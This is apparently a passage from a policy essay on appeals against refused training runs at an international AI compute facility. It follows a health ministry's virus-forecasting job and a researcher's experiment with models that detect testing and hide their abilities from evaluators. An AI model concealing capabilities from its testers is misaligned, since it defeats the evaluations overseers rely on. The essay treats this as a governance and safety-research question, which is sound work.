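Each applicant receives a letter with a gist and a list of standard safeguards, a feature adapted from American export licence denials. Applicants may accept restrictions they don't need because agreeing is quicker than appealing. The ministry, for example, might delete every virus record to avoid losing an outbreak season. The facility could let the ministry run the restricted job immediately and appeal over the rest.

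The ministry appeals in the state's name, as a country would at the Green Climate Fund, while the researcher appeals alone, as petitioners do at the UN.

The researcher's government could reasonably object that it may be held responsible for an accident in a laboratory it never supported. It may also know something about the researcher that the facility does not. The review body should therefore send the government the appeal and invite its comments, but not let it stop the case.

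The researcher also has to pay for the appeal. The Green Climate Fund's Board can refund a country's reasonable costs, but only if the country wins and the Mechanism recommends it. A later refund doesn't help someone who can't afford to hire a lawyer. The Ombudsperson's office has instead looked for lawyers willing to represent petitioners for free. Free help could encourage some weak appeals, but a lawyer can also tell an applicant that a case is hopeless.

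### Choosing the reviewers

Each appeal goes to three reviewers. A lawyer chairs, an AI scientist examines the code and training plan, and the third reviewer specializes in the danger at issue. The ministry's appeal gets a virologist, and the researcher's gets an expert in testing AI models. WTO panels can take advice from outside scientists, but a scientist with a vote can also stop the lawyers from misunderstanding that advice. However, the other two reviewers may defer to the specialist, letting one opinion decide the case. A second specialist should check the technical findings before the reviewers vote.

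There may not be many candidates. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. They also quote David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Reviewing a model is easier than building one, so the facility could also recruit from universities and government testing institutes. It would still have trouble finding someone who understood the work and had no connection with a competitor.

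Under Article X of the draft treaty, when a suspicious site is inspected, the state under inspection and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and the Technical Body keeps lists of acceptable people. The facility could let the applicant and the screeners approve reviewers from a similar list. If the two sides have not agreed within ten days, an independent official should choose, as the WTO's Director-General can.

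The large member state is not formally a party to the ministry's appeal, because the facility made the refusal. Conflict-of-interest rules should still cover the state. It should have to disclose that one of its companies sells a competing model, and neither its citizens nor the company's former staff should review the case.

Excluding American and Chinese citizens from every appeal would go too far, since most frontier AI work takes place in those two countries. They could hear an appeal if their government had not objected to the workload and had no commercial interest in it. A reviewer may still feel pressure to please a powerful government in the hope of a job there later. Banning reviewers from such jobs for a few years would help. This would be milder than the World Bank Panel's lifetime ban, but it would still put off some candidates.

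### While the refusals stand

The draft treaty forbids a training run from starting without approval, and a compute facility should keep both refusals in force during the review. Running the ministry's model before deciding the appeal could make the appeal pointless. The applicants can fairly object that keeping the refusals in force leaves the facility with no reason to hurry, as Eldridge could have said about his benefits. The facility should set a deadline of perhaps 90 days and reserve compute hours for the strongest appeals, which the chair could identify in a quick first assessment.

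A different rule makes sense when staff stop a workload that is already running. The facility should save the partly trained model and pause first, because a few days' delay will rarely ruin a project. The draft treaty offers one way to limit such emergency powers. Its Director-General can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

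Copying the expiry date exactly would be dangerous, because a run with worrying abilities could restart only as a result of the reviewers being late. The pause should continue until the reviewers decide, and the applicant should receive extra hours if the decision takes longer than 30 days.

Suppose an epidemic begins while the ministry is waiting. The WTO has shorter time limits for urgent cases, and under the draft treaty, governments should explain themselves within five days. A single reviewer could decide within five days whether to allow the part of the model that predicts hospital demand, which needs no virus sequences. But applicants can easily claim urgency, and reviewers in a hurry make more mistakes. In the earlier example, admitting four dangerous workloads instead of two halved the break-even point. An urgent ruling should therefore be able to allow only a supervised or reduced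 run.

### Hearing the evidence

The Green Climate Fund's Mechanism decides facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning it accepts a claim that is more likely true than not. This standard would suit the question of whether a military laboratory helped the ministry, but it would be a bad test of whether a workload is safe. Of the 132 refused workloads in the numerical example, 36 (27%) are dangerous. A reviewer who applied the standard and knew nothing else about the workloads would admit them all, because each is more likely harmless than dangerous. If running a dangerous workload does 36 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, reviewers should admit a workload only when they put the chance of danger below about 2.7%.

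Nobody can measure that chance so precisely, which is a serious objection to writing a percentage into the rules. The UN's test of a reasonable and credible basis is easier to use, though two panels might understand "reasonable" very differently. Reviewers could apply that test to the danger and decide ordinary facts on the balance of probabilities.

The ministry denies working with the military, and the large member state at first refuses to show anyone its intelligence report. Under the Green Climate Fund's procedures, if someone withholds relevant information, the Mechanism can rely on the best available evidence, draw inferences, give less weight to their views, and name in its report whoever caused the difficulty. A compute review body could warn the member state that it would do the same. Intelligence agencies would object that this penalises them for protecting their sources. The reviewers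 should therefore first offer to have a security-cleared person read the report at the agency's own offices, which the member state accepts in this case.

A special advocate can then argue about the report on the ministry's behalf, as in Britain, and an independent scientist can vet the questions. The advocate asks about everyone who handled the data, to avoid revealing the allegation. The answers show that the laboratory sequenced some samples during an earlier outbreak and had no part in designing the model.

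The reviewers should question the ministry's officials in person. In *Mathews*, written evidence was enough because the cases depended mainly on medical reports, while *Goldberg* required a chance to speak because the honesty of witnesses was often in dispute. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) similarly calls in-person interviews critical to judging a petitioner's credibility. But travel and interpreters would take up part of the 90 days, and a confident speaker may seem more honest than a nervous one.

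The researcher's appeal involves no secret intelligence, so an exchange of written arguments may be enough. But the researcher probably understands the method better than the screeners do. The screeners may have refused a harmless experiment because the method was unfamiliar to them, or the researcher may be too attached to the method to notice a danger. The specialist reviewer could run a very small version on an isolated machine to see how well the method works. That would give better evidence than either side's prediction, but if the small model failed to hide anything, the reviewers would still learn little about a larger one.

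### The two rulings

The reviewers accept that the military laboratory's role was harmless but agree with the screeners about the virus sequences. They approve the ministry's job without the sequences, provided the finished model stays on the facility's machines. Like the UN Ombudsperson, they judge the case as it stands now. The ministry gets its forecasts of hospital demand but loses much of its ability to predict outbreaks, the project's main purpose.

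The large member state still wants to block the job. Under a rule borrowed from the UN, the ruling takes effect after a fixed period unless every member agrees to reverse it. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. The founders could limit the rule to small, supervised jobs like this one and let either power demand a second panel for anything larger. Small states would lose some protection in return for the two powers' participation.

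In the researcher's case, the draft ruling upholds the refusal but allows the experiment on a much weaker model, which the facility will delete afterwards. The reviewers show both sides the draft, as a WTO panel would. The researcher points out that the weaker model cannot recognise when someone is testing it, so the experiment would find nothing. The reviewers agree to a somewhat larger one. The researcher gets only one round of comments, because a dishonest applicant could use repeated rounds to bargain for the largest model the facility would allow.

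The researcher can now test the detection methods, although success on a modest model would not prove that they work on the most capable ones. If the full experiment is the only way to find out, somebody has to decide whether the answer is worth building a model designed to deceive its testers. The facility might run the experiment itself and give the researcher only the results. It would then control work the researcher had hoped to do independently, including any study of flaws in the facility's own tests.

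Finally, the review body publishes a version of each ruling without the sensitive passages, so that later applicants can see how it applied the rules. The UN Security Council report suggests doing this for people who come off the sanctions list, but warns that governments may share less if they expect publication. The ministry's ruling is easier to publish than the researcher's, because describing which models can hide their abilities, and from which tests, would help someone trying to build such a model.
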